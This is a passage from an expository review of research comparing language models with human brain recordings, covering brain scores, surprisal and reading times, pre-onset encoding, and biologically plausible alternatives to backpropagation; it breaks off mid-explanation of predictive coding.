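Schrimpf's team also measured how well each model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles, by training a simple classifier on the model's fixed representations. Models that predicted better tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the three sets. The correlation was statistically significant for both fMRI sets but not for the electrode set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to better predict how long 179 people took to read each word of a story.

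Schrimpf and colleagues then repeated the comparison with labelled tasks from GLUE, such as judging grammaticality or entailment. Performance on these tasks was not significantly related to brain scores. The researchers took this contrast as evidence that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language.

The contrast is weaker evidence about learning than it looks, because the researchers did not compare models trained on labels with models trained by prediction. Almost all the models had learned from unlabelled text, and the GLUE labels were used only to train a classifier on top of them. The researchers considered a direct comparison too expensive because it would have meant retraining many models from scratch.

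The largest GPT-2 still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average with random parameters, which is harder to explain by learning. Random vectors of the same size for each word scored below 15%, so the large number of inputs to the regression did not explain the result. Schrimpf's team suggested that the transformer's design already resembles the brain's in some useful way, perhaps because evolution gave the cortex a structure that makes language easier to learn.

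### Comparisons with the same training data

The 43 models differed in design, size, training text and objective all at once. Caucheteux and King instead trained 36 transformers on the same Wikipedia text, some to predict the next word and others to predict masked words. They saved each model at many stages of training and compared it with recordings of 102 people reading 400 separate Dutch sentences.

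Brain scores rose with accuracy at word prediction, with a correlation of 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG. Accuracy predicted a model's brain score better than its size, objective or amount of training did. But among next-word models, the fMRI score peaked at 0.056 in a model that guessed 32% of words correctly, and the most accurate models, which guessed 46%, had significantly lower scores. Untrained models averaged 0.019, so learning contributed to the scores.

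All the trained models in this comparison learned by predicting words, so it cannot show whether training with labels would have produced similar representations. Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) included both self-supervised and supervised training in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*. They trained copies of wav2vec 2.0, a transformer that takes recorded sound as input, on 600 hours of speech. In self-supervised training, a program hid parts of the recording, and the model had to pick the right sound for each gap from a set of candidates. In supervised training, the model had to name the speech sounds, using labels that a program derived from written transcripts. A third version was left untrained, with random parameters.

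The team compared these models with fMRI recordings of 412 people listening to audiobooks in English, French or Mandarin. The self-supervised model predicted brain activity significantly better than the untrained one in all four speech areas they examined. Its early layers best predicted activity in the areas of cortex that first receive sound, and its deeper layers best predicted activity in areas associated with later stages of language processing.

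Millet and colleagues concluded that self-supervised learning is enough to produce brain-like representations of speech. This matters because it means that such representations can develop without labels and from an amount of speech that an infant could plausibly hear. The result doesn't show that labels can't produce them, or that infants learn by filling gaps in sound. The supervised model also had a different output layer and training settings, so labels weren't the only difference between the models.

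### English-to-German translation and the brain

Antonello and Huth accept that models that predict words better often predict brain recordings better, but they dispute the explanation. They compared 97 representations taken from the layers of language models, translation systems and programs that label grammar or names. How well a representation predicted brain recordings correlated at 0.85 with how well it predicted the next word.

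They then measured how useful each representation is in general. For each one, they trained a small network to compress GloVe vectors into 20 numbers, keeping the information needed to reconstruct that representation. They then tested how well those 20 numbers could reconstruct each of the other 96. This measure of general usefulness correlated with brain scores (0.86) about as strongly as next-word performance did.

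A third measure, based only on how well each representation could reconstruct one from an English-to-German translation system, had a correlation of 0.78 with brain scores. The reasoning that linked next-word prediction to the brain would also suggest that the listeners were translating the stories into German, although none of them spoke it fluently. A simpler explanation is that information about words' grammar, meaning and topic helps with both prediction and translation, and also raises brain scores.

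The researchers' second argument compares two layers of the 12-layer GPT-2. The last layer is best at predicting the next word, but the ninth gives a higher brain score. A regression using both layers did not explain significantly more variance than one using only the ninth. If some brain area encoded a forecast of the next word in the way GPT-2's last layer does, including that layer should have improved the fit.

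The German comparison is a strong objection to inferring a learning objective from a correlation. The argument from layers is narrower, because GPT-2's ninth layer also learned entirely through next-token prediction. A brain could likewise have learned by prediction and use the resulting representations mostly for understanding. The layer results are therefore evidence about what the brain encodes during listening, but much weaker evidence about how it learned. Antonello and Huth do not regard their results as evidence against prediction in the brain.

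### Sentences from the same passage

A more damaging objection to Schrimpf's results concerns how the data were split. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 2021 comparison assigned individual sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Neighbouring sentences tend to have similar recordings because brain recordings change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to language.

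Suppose a voxel's responses to the first three sentences of a passage are 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1. If the second sentence is in the test set and the other two are in the training set, a program can predict 1.15 for the second by averaging the responses to the other two, without using any information about the words. Researchers can prevent this by putting the whole passage in the test set.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model that contains only information about which sentences are neighbours and which come from different passages. It gives neighbouring sentences similar lists of numbers, and sentences from different passages unrelated ones. When the data were split at random into training and test sets, this model predicted all three sets of brain recordings about as well as the largest GPT-2, or better. When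 whole passages, sentences or stories were held out for testing, its score fell to zero, as it must for a model with no other information. GPT-2's score also fell but stayed above zero.

With these stricter splits and ridge regression, several of the 2021 conclusions no longer held. Next-word models no longer consistently had higher brain scores than masked-word models or recurrent networks. Better next-word prediction correlated with higher brain scores only when the comparison included word vectors, which do badly at both. Among models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three sets.

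Hadidi and colleagues next asked how much of GPT-2's remaining success came from simple features. They used the position of a word or sentence, the number of words in each stretch of text and, for the passages, GloVe vectors. The calculation compares the variance explained with and without GPT-2:

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) / R² of GPT-2

For example, suppose the simple features explain 4.5% of the variance, GPT-2 explains 5%, and both together explain 5.2%. GPT-2 then adds 0.7 percentage points to what the simple features explain. That is 14% of the 5% GPT-2 explains alone, so the simple features account for the other 86%. The actual results were similar.

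| Recordings | Share of GPT-2's explained variance that simple features account for |
|---|---|
| Passages (fMRI) | over 85% |
| Sentences (electrodes) | over 80% |
| Stories (fMRI) | nearly 100% |

Sentence position and the number of words accounted for over 98% of the untrained GPT-2's score in every set of recordings. Feghhi and colleagues explain that a random network can contain this information because GPT-2's input includes each token's position, so sentences in the same position get similar representations even before training. A step in the first layer also gives each token's numbers a slightly positive average, so their sum across a sentence grows with its length. On these recordings, the untrained model's score no longer supports the idea that transformers have a brain-like design.

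The two critical papers share all five authors and use the same recordings, so they don't independently confirm each other. A word's position in the sentence may also reflect real language processing, since activity in the electrode recordings rises over the course of a sentence, perhaps because readers are building up its meaning. The datasets are also small, which puts models with many features at a disadvantage in the regression.

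The criticism also applies to only part of the field. Hadidi's team reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one of them used random splits. They list Caucheteux and King's study among those that held out contiguous data, and they acknowledge that research with longer stories often finds that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better.

The results still suggest that the relation between predicting words and predicting brain activity has limits. The comparisons that found it most clearly included very poor word predictors, such as word vectors or networks at the start of training. Among the better models, brain scores levelled off or fell in Caucheteux and King's study, and Hadidi's team found no reliable relation. A model needs to learn a lot about language to predict brain activity well, but getting even better at predicting words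 need not make it more brain-like.

The choice of split also affects a claim about how much training text a model needs to score well. A 2024 study by Hosseini and others found that models like GPT-2 reach high scores on the passage recordings after training on about as much language as a child encounters. But that study also used random splits, as Hadidi and colleagues point out, and with such splits a model trained on no text scores as well as GPT-2. The scores are therefore poor evidence for the finding, though it may still be correct.

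### Three languages and the order of layers

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The study kept whole ten-minute stretches of the story out of the training data. A multilingual version of BERT predicted activity significantly in many of the same brain areas for all three language groups. The correlations were small, averaging at most 0.038 across any large network of areas.

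Word vectors that ignore context did as well as BERT or better, but one comparison suggested that context still matters. In 46 of 416 brain regions, BERT's last layer explained additional variance beyond its own word vectors from before the first layer. The word vectors explained no significant additional variance in any region. The study may have underestimated the value of context, because BERT received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, while the listeners had heard the whole story so far. However, the story is simple, and individual words may reveal much of what is happening.

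Yang's team also found no consistent progression from early layers in sensory areas to later layers in areas that combine information. The layer that best predicted a given region differed between languages. This seems to conflict with Millet's findings, possibly because wav2vec 2.0 starts from sound, which its layers have to turn into something closer to words, while BERT starts from written words. It may also be because fMRI is too slow to follow the processing of individual words. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, which used electrodes, reports that successive layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 correspond to successive moments of activity in Broca's area, a language region at the front of the brain.

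A model's training language also affects its brain scores. In *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mostly on Chinese, had its highest brain score for Chinese, and its scores for English and French were 69% and 64% as high. LLaMA-2-7B did best on English and worst on Chinese. This reversal suggests that brain scores partly reflect what a model has learned about a language, since sentence length and position alone would not obviously produce it. The models may also split Chinese and English into tokens differently, which could contribute to the gap.

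### Making a model less brain-like

Most of this research compares existing models, so brain scores may vary with many other properties. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the brain score deliberately. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model with two outputs, one predicting words and the other predicting fMRI recordings of people reading the same text. The second output learned to predict the recordings as well as it could, but the training program reversed the sign of the gradients passed from this output back to the language model, so the model's own parameters changed to make the recordings harder to predict.

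For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the same way but put the fMRI images in the wrong order, so those copies did not lose information that matched the brain. They kept only pairs of models that differed significantly in brain score but not in word prediction. For BERT and one of the two sets of recordings, this left six of eight participants.

The less brain-like models did worse overall on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and reasoning. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weaker for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other. Models improved on the tests when the researchers trained them to predict brain recordings more accurately.

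Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for a model's linguistic competence. Their experiment shows that the two depend on overlapping information, which a correlation across finished models could not establish. But the overlap may be ordinary information about grammar and meaning. Removing the information that helps predict a reader's brain response to "dog" could remove information about dogs, and the model would then do worse on tests that need it. The result fits Antonello and Huth's explanation at least as well as the idea that competence requires processing language as the brain does.

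### A reanalysis with stricter controls

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reached the most negative conclusion. Jia set four tests, and no model passed any of them. A model had to beat control features, such as random numbers or its own representations shifted in time; reproduce patterns of similarity between brains; lose accuracy in the expected places when Jia removed a particular kind of information; and come close to the agreement between brain recordings. Jia classified all 146 combined results as explained by the controls.

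The controls are useful because high-dimensional representations can predict a slowly changing signal for uninteresting reasons. The negative result is less informative, because the language model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons. The analysis therefore mostly failed to find the basic effect that other researchers are trying to explain. Jia, the sole author, also reanalysed data that others had already processed, with few independent recording sessions, and 378 of the 414 comparisons came from one dataset. When Jia used one brain recording to predict the pattern in another, the expected similarity appeared in one dataset but not in a second.

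In their review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call language models the best available predictors of activity in the brain's language areas. This compares them only with other models. They can be the best predictors even if a large share of the activity remains unexplained and much of what they do explain comes from word meanings and position.

### Why the same score can come from different kinds of learning

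When a model predicts held-out recordings better than simple features do, its representations contain information that the brain activity also carries, and a weighted sum can extract it. The evidence for this is good for word meanings and weaker but still positive for the effects of context, since BERT's last layer improves predictions in some regions. Researchers can also use brain scores to find where in the brain this information is available.

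The regression limits any stronger conclusion. Suppose one model encodes a word as two numbers, a and b, and a voxel's activity is 3a + b. Another model might encode the same word as a + b and a − b. Weighting those numbers by 2 and 1 gives 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. Apart from the effect of the ridge penalty, the two models get the same brain score, although their encodings differ and may have been computed in different ways.

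A model's brain score depends on the representations it ends up with, not on how it learned them. If the parameters of a trained GPT-2 were copied into a new network, that network would get the same score as the original without any training. A network trained to reproduce GPT-2's representations, using them as labels, would approach the same score through supervised learning.

Experiments like Millet's can narrow the possibilities if they change only the training objective and keep the network and its input the same. If one objective consistently did better, that would show that it tends to produce more brain-like representations, but a brain could still form similar ones in a different way. Showing that the brain predicts requires other evidence, such as activity before a person hears a word, which *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*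 examines.

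## Whether the brain predicts the next word

Researchers have also looked for prediction more directly than by comparing representations. Some measure how people respond to a word after it appears, and others look for traces of a word in the brain before the listener hears it. Both effects are easy to find, but showing that prediction causes them is harder.

### Responses after an unexpected word

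In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported that a word that makes no sense in its sentence produces a distinctive electrical response in the brain. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) record a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, so researchers call it the N400. "Socks" in "She spread the bread with socks" should produce a much larger N400 than "butter". According to the review *Prediction in reading*, even words that make sense produce a larger N400 the less expected they are.

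*Tracking Naturalistic Linguistic Predictions with Deep Neural Language Models* (2019) found a similar response in people simply listening to a story. A transformer's estimates of each word's unpredictability explained the EEG much better than estimates from a model that used only the preceding two words. They also explained it better than a measure of how much each word's meaning differed from its context, so the response is not just a reaction to a change of topic.

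Even so, a strong response to an unexpected word doesn't necessarily mean that the brain had predicted another one. A program could look up how often words occur together only after each word arrives, and spend longer on rare combinations. It would take longer over "socks" than over "butter" without having predicted either. Fitting a word into the sentence, which psychologists call integration, might likewise take the brain more work when the word is improbable.

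### Surprisal and reading times

Surprisal theory gives a formula for this extra work. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, state it as:

processing cost ∝ −log p(word | context)

John Hale derived the formula in 2001 from the sentence structures that each new word rules out. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most readers first take the dog to be what the hiker found, but "was" shows that "the dog" begins a new clause. Suppose that, before "was", structures with a new clause have a total probability of 2%, and "was" follows in 5% of those cases. Then only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of the original probability remains, and the surprisal is −log₂ 0.001, or about 10 bits. With "found that the dog", the new clause would be certain, and the surprisal of "was" would be only −log₂ 0.05, or about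 4.3 bits.

Roger Levy derived the same quantity in 2008 from how far the reader's beliefs shift. In the example, each structure that is still possible becomes 1,000 times as probable as before, and log₂ 1,000 is again about 10 bits. In both derivations, the reader can do all the processing after seeing "was". Hale proposed surprisal as a measure of how hard a word is to integrate, not as a measure of prediction.

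The formula implies that each halving of a word's probability should add the same amount to its reading time, whether from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Testing this requires good estimates of small probabilities, which language models can supply. Asking people to guess the next word doesn't provide them, because 50 guesses cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. According to *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024), Smith and Levy found this logarithmic relation in 2013, and Shain and others found it again when they reanalysed the same data with newer models. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) reports the same relation in every language tested, across five language families.

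If people read by making the same predictions as a language model, models that predict text better should also fit reading times better. They do up to a point, but Oh and Schuler showed in 2023 that larger models with lower loss fit reading times worse. The best fit comes from models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. A rare name or an obscure fact may appear often enough in a large model's training data for the model to predict it, but it would surprise most readers. Models also predict repeated passages far better than people do.

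*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times depend on simple statistics of short word sequences. The models whose probabilities most resembled those of n-gram models fitted eye movements best. The pattern seems to extend to brain responses. *Encoding EEG Signals to Examine Human-Like Next-Word Prediction Behaviour in Language Models* (Quach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models did not consistently come closer to readers' EEG responses, even though advanced models guessed the next word about as accurately as people.

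### Sentences that mislead the reader

Sentences like the one about the hiker are a harder test because they slow readers down far more than ordinary sentences. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading such sentences, unambiguous versions of them, and ordinary sentences. They took 409 sets of surprisal estimates from six families of language models, including many snapshots of the same models during training. For each set, they measured how surprisal related to reading times in the ordinary sentences, then used that relation to predict how much the ambiguity would slow reading.

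The table shows averages for three kinds of misleading sentence. Each figure is the increase over the unambiguous version at the word that resolves the ambiguity, such as "was".

| Measure | Readers | Largest prediction from surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before the eyes move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of backward eye movements | 92% | 8% |
| Time on the word before the eyes move back | 51 ms | 6 ms |
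| Total time, including rereading, after the eyes move back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal explains most of the delay when readers carry on, but very little of the rereading. At the next word, where the effects of a difficult word often appear, ambiguity added 584 ms to the time in the last row. Even at a generous estimate of 12.4 ms per bit, surprisal would have to rise by 47 bits to account for this, making the word more than 100 trillion times less probable. The model used for that estimate gave no word in the materials a surprisal above 25 bits.

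A different formula linking surprisal to reading time would not solve the problem either. Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers looked back, they took an average of 802 ms to move on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in misleading ones. A formula based on surprisal alone cannot predict both times. The researchers conclude that readers who misjudge a sentence's structure need extra time to detect or repair the error. *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (2026) also found that a model with several distinct reading processes fitted human behaviour better than one based on GPT-2's surprisal.

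Yoshida and colleagues defend surprisal theory by arguing that the models' probabilities may not match people's. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on misleading sentences so that its surprisal matched human reading times. The fine-tuned models captured the slowdown on new sentences with different verbs, and on types of misleading sentence left out of training. They also predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before fine-tuning.

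This shows that one set of probabilities can explain reading times for both kinds of sentence in an experiment where people revealed the text one word at a time. Those readers could not look back, however, so the experiment does not address the rereading that Timkey and colleagues measured. Fine-tuning on reading times could also have raised a word's surprisal to account for the time spent repairing a mistake, regardless of how probable the reader found the word. Comparing the model's probabilities with readers' own guesses might show whether this happened, although guesses are unreliable for improbable words. Yoshida and colleagues themselves ask what evidence could refute surprisal theory if researchers may adjust the probabilities in this way.

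### Brain activity before the word

Finding brain activity that reflects a word before the listener hears it would seem to avoid the problem of integration. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), looked for such activity in nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes on or in their brains. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast without being asked to predict anything.

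The researchers fitted encoding models for 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, with a separate regression for each moment before and after a word began. The fit was best 150 to 200 ms after the start of the word. With GloVe vectors, it was better than chance from about 800 ms before the start, and it was better for predictable words. With GPT-2's representations, it was better than chance up to four seconds before. Four seconds is about 11 words at the podcast's average pace, and nobody can name a particular word that far ahead. The early fit could arise because GPT-2's representation of a word also contains information about the words before it.

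Goldstein and colleagues also examined words that GPT-2 guessed wrongly. After "our story begins deep in the", for instance, its first guess was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". Before the speaker said such a word, the patients' brain activity matched the vector of GPT-2's guess, and afterwards it matched the vector of the word they heard. The researchers took this as clear evidence that the brain makes similar guesses.

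In 2023 Caucheteux, Gramfort and King reported evidence that the brain predicts over longer distances. They found that an encoding model predicted fMRI recordings of people listening to stories more accurately when it also received representations of upcoming words. Frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than areas at earlier stages of processing.

### Signs of prediction where nothing predicts

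*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for such results. Neighbouring words are related, so a word carries information about the one before it. The paper's main recordings used MEG to measure the brain activity of three people as they listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories.

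Suppose the activity in a brain region is 5 when the listener hears "Sherlock" and 1 for every other word, and "Holmes" follows "Sherlock" 80% of the time it occurs. The average activity one word before "Holmes" is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A regression given the vector for "Holmes" can learn this and predict the earlier activity well, even though the region responds only to the current word. Predictable words tend to be more strongly associated with the words before them, so the regression should also work better for them.

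The researchers first replicated the two signs of prediction in the MEG recordings. Brain activity before a word matched that word's vector, and the match was closer for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly. Even vectors of 300 random numbers, which identify a word but contain no information about its meaning, matched brain activity before the word began.

Next, they replaced the brain recordings with two things that cannot predict. One was the vector of the word being spoken at each moment. The other was the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. Using the same regression, they found both signs of prediction in each, and found them again in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

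In a second set of recordings, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech. Brain activity before a word still matched the word's vector, but neither the brain activity nor the sound matched more closely when the word was predictable. This similarity suggests that the brain results depend on the speech people heard. The evidence is limited because each participant heard less than a tenth as many words and the sound measurements were poorer.

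Goldstein and colleagues had already tried to remove the effect of related words, but Schönmann and colleagues found that these methods do not work. One method was to keep only the first occurrence of each pair of neighbouring words. This cut the Sherlock Holmes material from 85,719 words to 43,670, but even random vectors could still predict the sound before a word.

The other method removes from each word's vector everything that a linear regression can predict from the previous word's vector. The corrected vectors no longer predict one another, but they still predict the earlier sound. The vector for "Holmes" still differs from every other word's vector, and "Sherlock" still comes just before it in the recording, so a new regression can relearn the connection from the speech or from the brain's response to it.

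Schönmann and colleagues do not report repeating the test with wrong guesses, but their objection may apply to those too. GPT-2 chose "ocean" based on the preceding words, so the vector for "ocean" should carry information about them. A regression could use that information to predict the brain's response to those words, even if the listener never thought of "ocean". The test would be more convincing if the guess matched the brain's response more closely than it matched the sound of the speech.

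The controls show that these signs are ambiguous, but they don't rule out prediction, since the brain could respond to related words and predict at the same time. The researchers suggest that brain activity before a word would be evidence of prediction if it matched the word better than the speech alone can explain. Their MEG data did not pass this test, but MEG is noisy, and electrodes on the brain might produce a different result. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, recommends experiments that intervene on the proposed cause, because encoding models can only find correlations.

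### Comparing activity before and after the word

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) used the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and those from the nine podcast listeners. They asked whether brain activity before a word has the same pattern as the activity the word later produces. If the brain activates "rainforest" in advance, a regression trained on activity after the word should also work on activity before it.

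A regression trained on activity 300 ms after a word began, when the match was closest, also worked on activity from before the word, but only shortly before it. This overlap could explain at most about 400 ms of the earlier match. Removing the correlation between activity before and after the word eliminated the overlap, but separate regressions could still match the earlier activity. Most of that activity was therefore not an early copy of the response to the word.

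In a second test, they added the next word's vector to the encoding model, as the 2023 fMRI study had done. This did not improve the fit until about 250 ms after the current word began. Words began 230 to 240 ms apart on average, so by then the listeners were usually hearing the next word. Adding the previous word's vector improved the fit straight away. The 2023 study may have found something different because fMRI can't separate such short intervals and because the study averaged the representations of several words for each image.

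The journal eLife published the paper with its reviewers' comments and judged the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer objected that the brain's prediction of a word need not resemble its response to that word, because it could represent several possible words at once, or only a rough meaning. Azizpour's team reasonably replied that their second test should detect any such representation that a linear regression can decode. A reviewer also noted that the team gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, which may be too few for long-range predictions. The reviewers asked for significance tests and a clearer account of how the team removed correlations.

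The two critical papers also disagree. Azizpour and colleagues removed the influence of the previous eight words from each vector and concluded that related words could not explain the early match. Schönmann and colleagues showed with the speech sounds that this kind of correction is not enough, so their explanation may still account for the match that remains after it. The papers are not independent, because they share an author, Jakub Szewczyk, and the main MEG recordings.

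Other researchers still report evidence for prediction. In *The predictive brain*, Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG and MEG from 29 people listening to an audiobook, and used three language models to estimate how predictable each noun was. More predictable nouns produced a smaller N400 and more brain activity before the noun began. Integration could also explain the smaller N400. The earlier activity is harder to explain this way, but it could reflect differences in the preceding words rather than prediction. In the podcast, for example, 52% of the words before predictable words were content words, such as nouns and verbs, compared with 45% before unpredictable words.

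### Prediction within phrases

GPT-2's training treats every next token in the same way, but the brain may be more selective. Zou, Poeppel, Ding and colleagues argue in Nature Neuroscience (April 2026) that grammatical phrases limit when and how far the brain predicts. On their account, when the brain processes "the old dog chased the cat", it should predict "dog", which continues a phrase, more precisely than "chased", which starts a new one, even when a language model assigns the two words equal probability.

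The preprint *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* describes three MEG experiments that measured responses to morphemes, the smallest units of meaning. The response to surprisal was stronger within a phrase than across a phrase boundary, and the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. Recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to English stories showed the same effect. ESI, the Frankfurt neuroscience institute where some of the researchers work, describes this as a compromise between accurate prediction and limited working memory.

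If this is right, people use context differently from a transformer, which can draw on every earlier token across any boundary. But the experiments measured responses after each morpheme, so the results do not by themselves show that the brain predicts less at the start of a new phrase. The new phrase might instead change how the brain integrates a word.

### Three claims about prediction

People can predict upcoming words. Fifty volunteers who read the podcast's transcript, seeing ten words at a time, guessed the next word correctly 28% of the time. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. A word's predictability for these readers correlated at 0.79 with GPT-2's estimate. *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns* used pairs of Mandarin sentences that strongly suggested the same last word, such as "baby". MEG recordings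 of brain activity showed patterns specific to the expected word before it appeared. The two sentences in a pair almost never shared a content word, so shared preceding words are unlikely to explain these patterns.

It is harder to show that people predict *routinely*. Reading times and the N400 vary with a word's probability even in ordinary stories. This makes it well established that people are sensitive to probability, but the effect could come from integrating each word after it appears. In conversation, people often reply with almost no pause, which suggests that they anticipate how the other person's turn will end, but they could do this without guessing every word. Experiments that use sentences with one almost certain ending, or that pause before the ending, may encourage people to predict more than usual. The recordings of ordinary listening were supposed to settle the matter, but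 researchers now dispute how to interpret them.

None of these experiments shows that people *learn* language by predicting it. In the theory of predictive coding, as Antonello describes it, the brain improves its model of the world by correcting its predictions. But the experiments mostly tested adults who already knew the language, and measured how they processed a word, not whether an error changed what they knew. A system can predict words without learning from its errors. GPT-2 did this in these studies, where it predicted every word of the stories with its parameters fixed. Evidence for learning by prediction would have to show that an error changes what a person expects later, and that such changes help build knowledge of a language.

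## How brains might learn from errors, rewards and replay

To learn from a wrong prediction, the brain must change connections between neurons, and many of the connections responsible lie far from where the error appears. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie in visual areas, speech areas or somewhere between them. Working out which connections to change, and by how much, is called the credit-assignment problem.

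Backpropagation solves this problem by giving every artificial neuron its own error. Leaving out a factor for how steeply the neuron responds to its input, the error of a neuron in an inner layer is:

error = Σ (strength of connection to neuron k × error of neuron k)

A neuron's error is the sum of the errors of the neurons it sends signals to, each multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose a neuron has a connection of 0.5 to one neuron whose error is 1, and a connection of −2 to another whose error is 0.5. Its error is 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so it should have been less active. Each connection into it then changes in proportion to this error times the activity of the sending neuron.

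A brain could learn without a separate error signal for each neuron by sending the same signal to all its neurons after a success and strengthening the connections that had just been active. Chemicals such as dopamine do reach many neurons at once, but *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* notes that researchers consider them too unspecific for the precise adjustments that backpropagation makes. Learning from a single shared signal also becomes slow in large networks. If 1,000 neurons each vary at random by one unit up or down, and the outcome depends on their sum, one neuron shifts the outcome by 1 while the others together typically shift it by about 32. Averaging out the influence of the others takes on the order of 1,000 trials.

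### Objections to backpropagation in neurons

Francis Crick, who had moved from genetics to neuroscience, criticised the new enthusiasm for brain-like networks. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) wrote that most of these networks were "unrealistic in important respects".

Backpropagation would be difficult for the brain partly because it multiplies errors by the strengths of the forward connections. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so the brain would need either a second set of connections with matching strengths or a fast signal travelling backwards along each axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Neurons do transport material backwards, but far too slowly. Connections in both directions are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) points out that they are not always present and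 do not match precisely in strength or sign.

Timing is another difficulty. A computer stores the activity of every artificial neuron during the forward pass, then uses these values in a separate backward pass. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) argues that real neural circuits run continuously, without clearly separate phases for responding and learning.

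Errors can also be positive or negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of times. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but other neurons would then have to distinguish this from an ordinary drop in activity. Feedback in the brain also affects how neurons respond, whereas errors pass back through an artificial network without changing the activity of its units.

*Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (2015) also raises the question of where the right answers would come from. Self-supervised learning is a good reply to this objection. As Whittington and Bogacz point out, if a brain area predicts the next moment of sight or sound, it always receives the right answer when that moment comes. But the brain would still have to get the resulting error to the right connections.

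### Random feedback

In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed that a network can learn even if its feedback connections don't match its forward ones. Their algorithm, feedback alignment, sends errors back through connections with random strengths that never change. These errors are of little use at first, but they become more useful as the forward connections adapt to the feedback.

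A network with one neuron per layer shows how a forward connection can come to match the sign of a feedback connection. Suppose both forward connections start at 0, the feedback connection is −1, the input is 1 and the output should be 1. The output is 0, so its error is 1, and the inner neuron receives an error of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the inner neuron's incoming connection becomes −0.1. On the next trial its activity is −0.1, so its outgoing connection changes by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.1) = −0.01. Both forward connections are now negative, so their product is positive and the output rises above 0. The outgoing connection now has the same sign as the feedback connection, so later errors will change the inner neuron's activity in the direction that reduces the output error.

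On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Feedback alignment still matched backpropagation after Lillicrap and colleagues randomly removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections. In another simulation, neurons fired at random moments, and forward and backward signals ran at the same time. The error rate was 1.8%.

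These results make the objection about exact symmetry much weaker. However, they do not explain how the brain would compute the error, and digit recognition is an easy task. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, feedback alignment works less well in deeper networks, although another group largely fixed this for some networks by rescaling each layer's outputs.

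### Settling before learning

Predictive coding, which Rao and Ballard proposed for vision, gives each neuron a local error to learn from. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) showed that such a network can approximate backpropagation. Each neuron that holds a value is paired with one that holds the error, which is the difference between that value and the predicted one.

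Suppose the sight of a café activates one inner neuron, which predicts the sound of a coffee machine and the smell of coffee. All connection strengths and activities are 1. One day the smell is there but the machine is silent, so the activity for the sound should have been 0.

Backpropagation gives the sound an error of −1, the smell an error of 0 and the inner neuron an error of −1. It therefore weakens the connection from the sight of the café to the inner neuron. The network will predict less sound next time, but also less smell, even though it predicted the smell correctly.

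A predictive coding network first fixes the sound at 0 and the smell at 1, and lets the inner neuron settle. Its activity falls from 1 to 2/3. At that point its own error, 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, equals the sum of the errors it receives from the sound and the smell:

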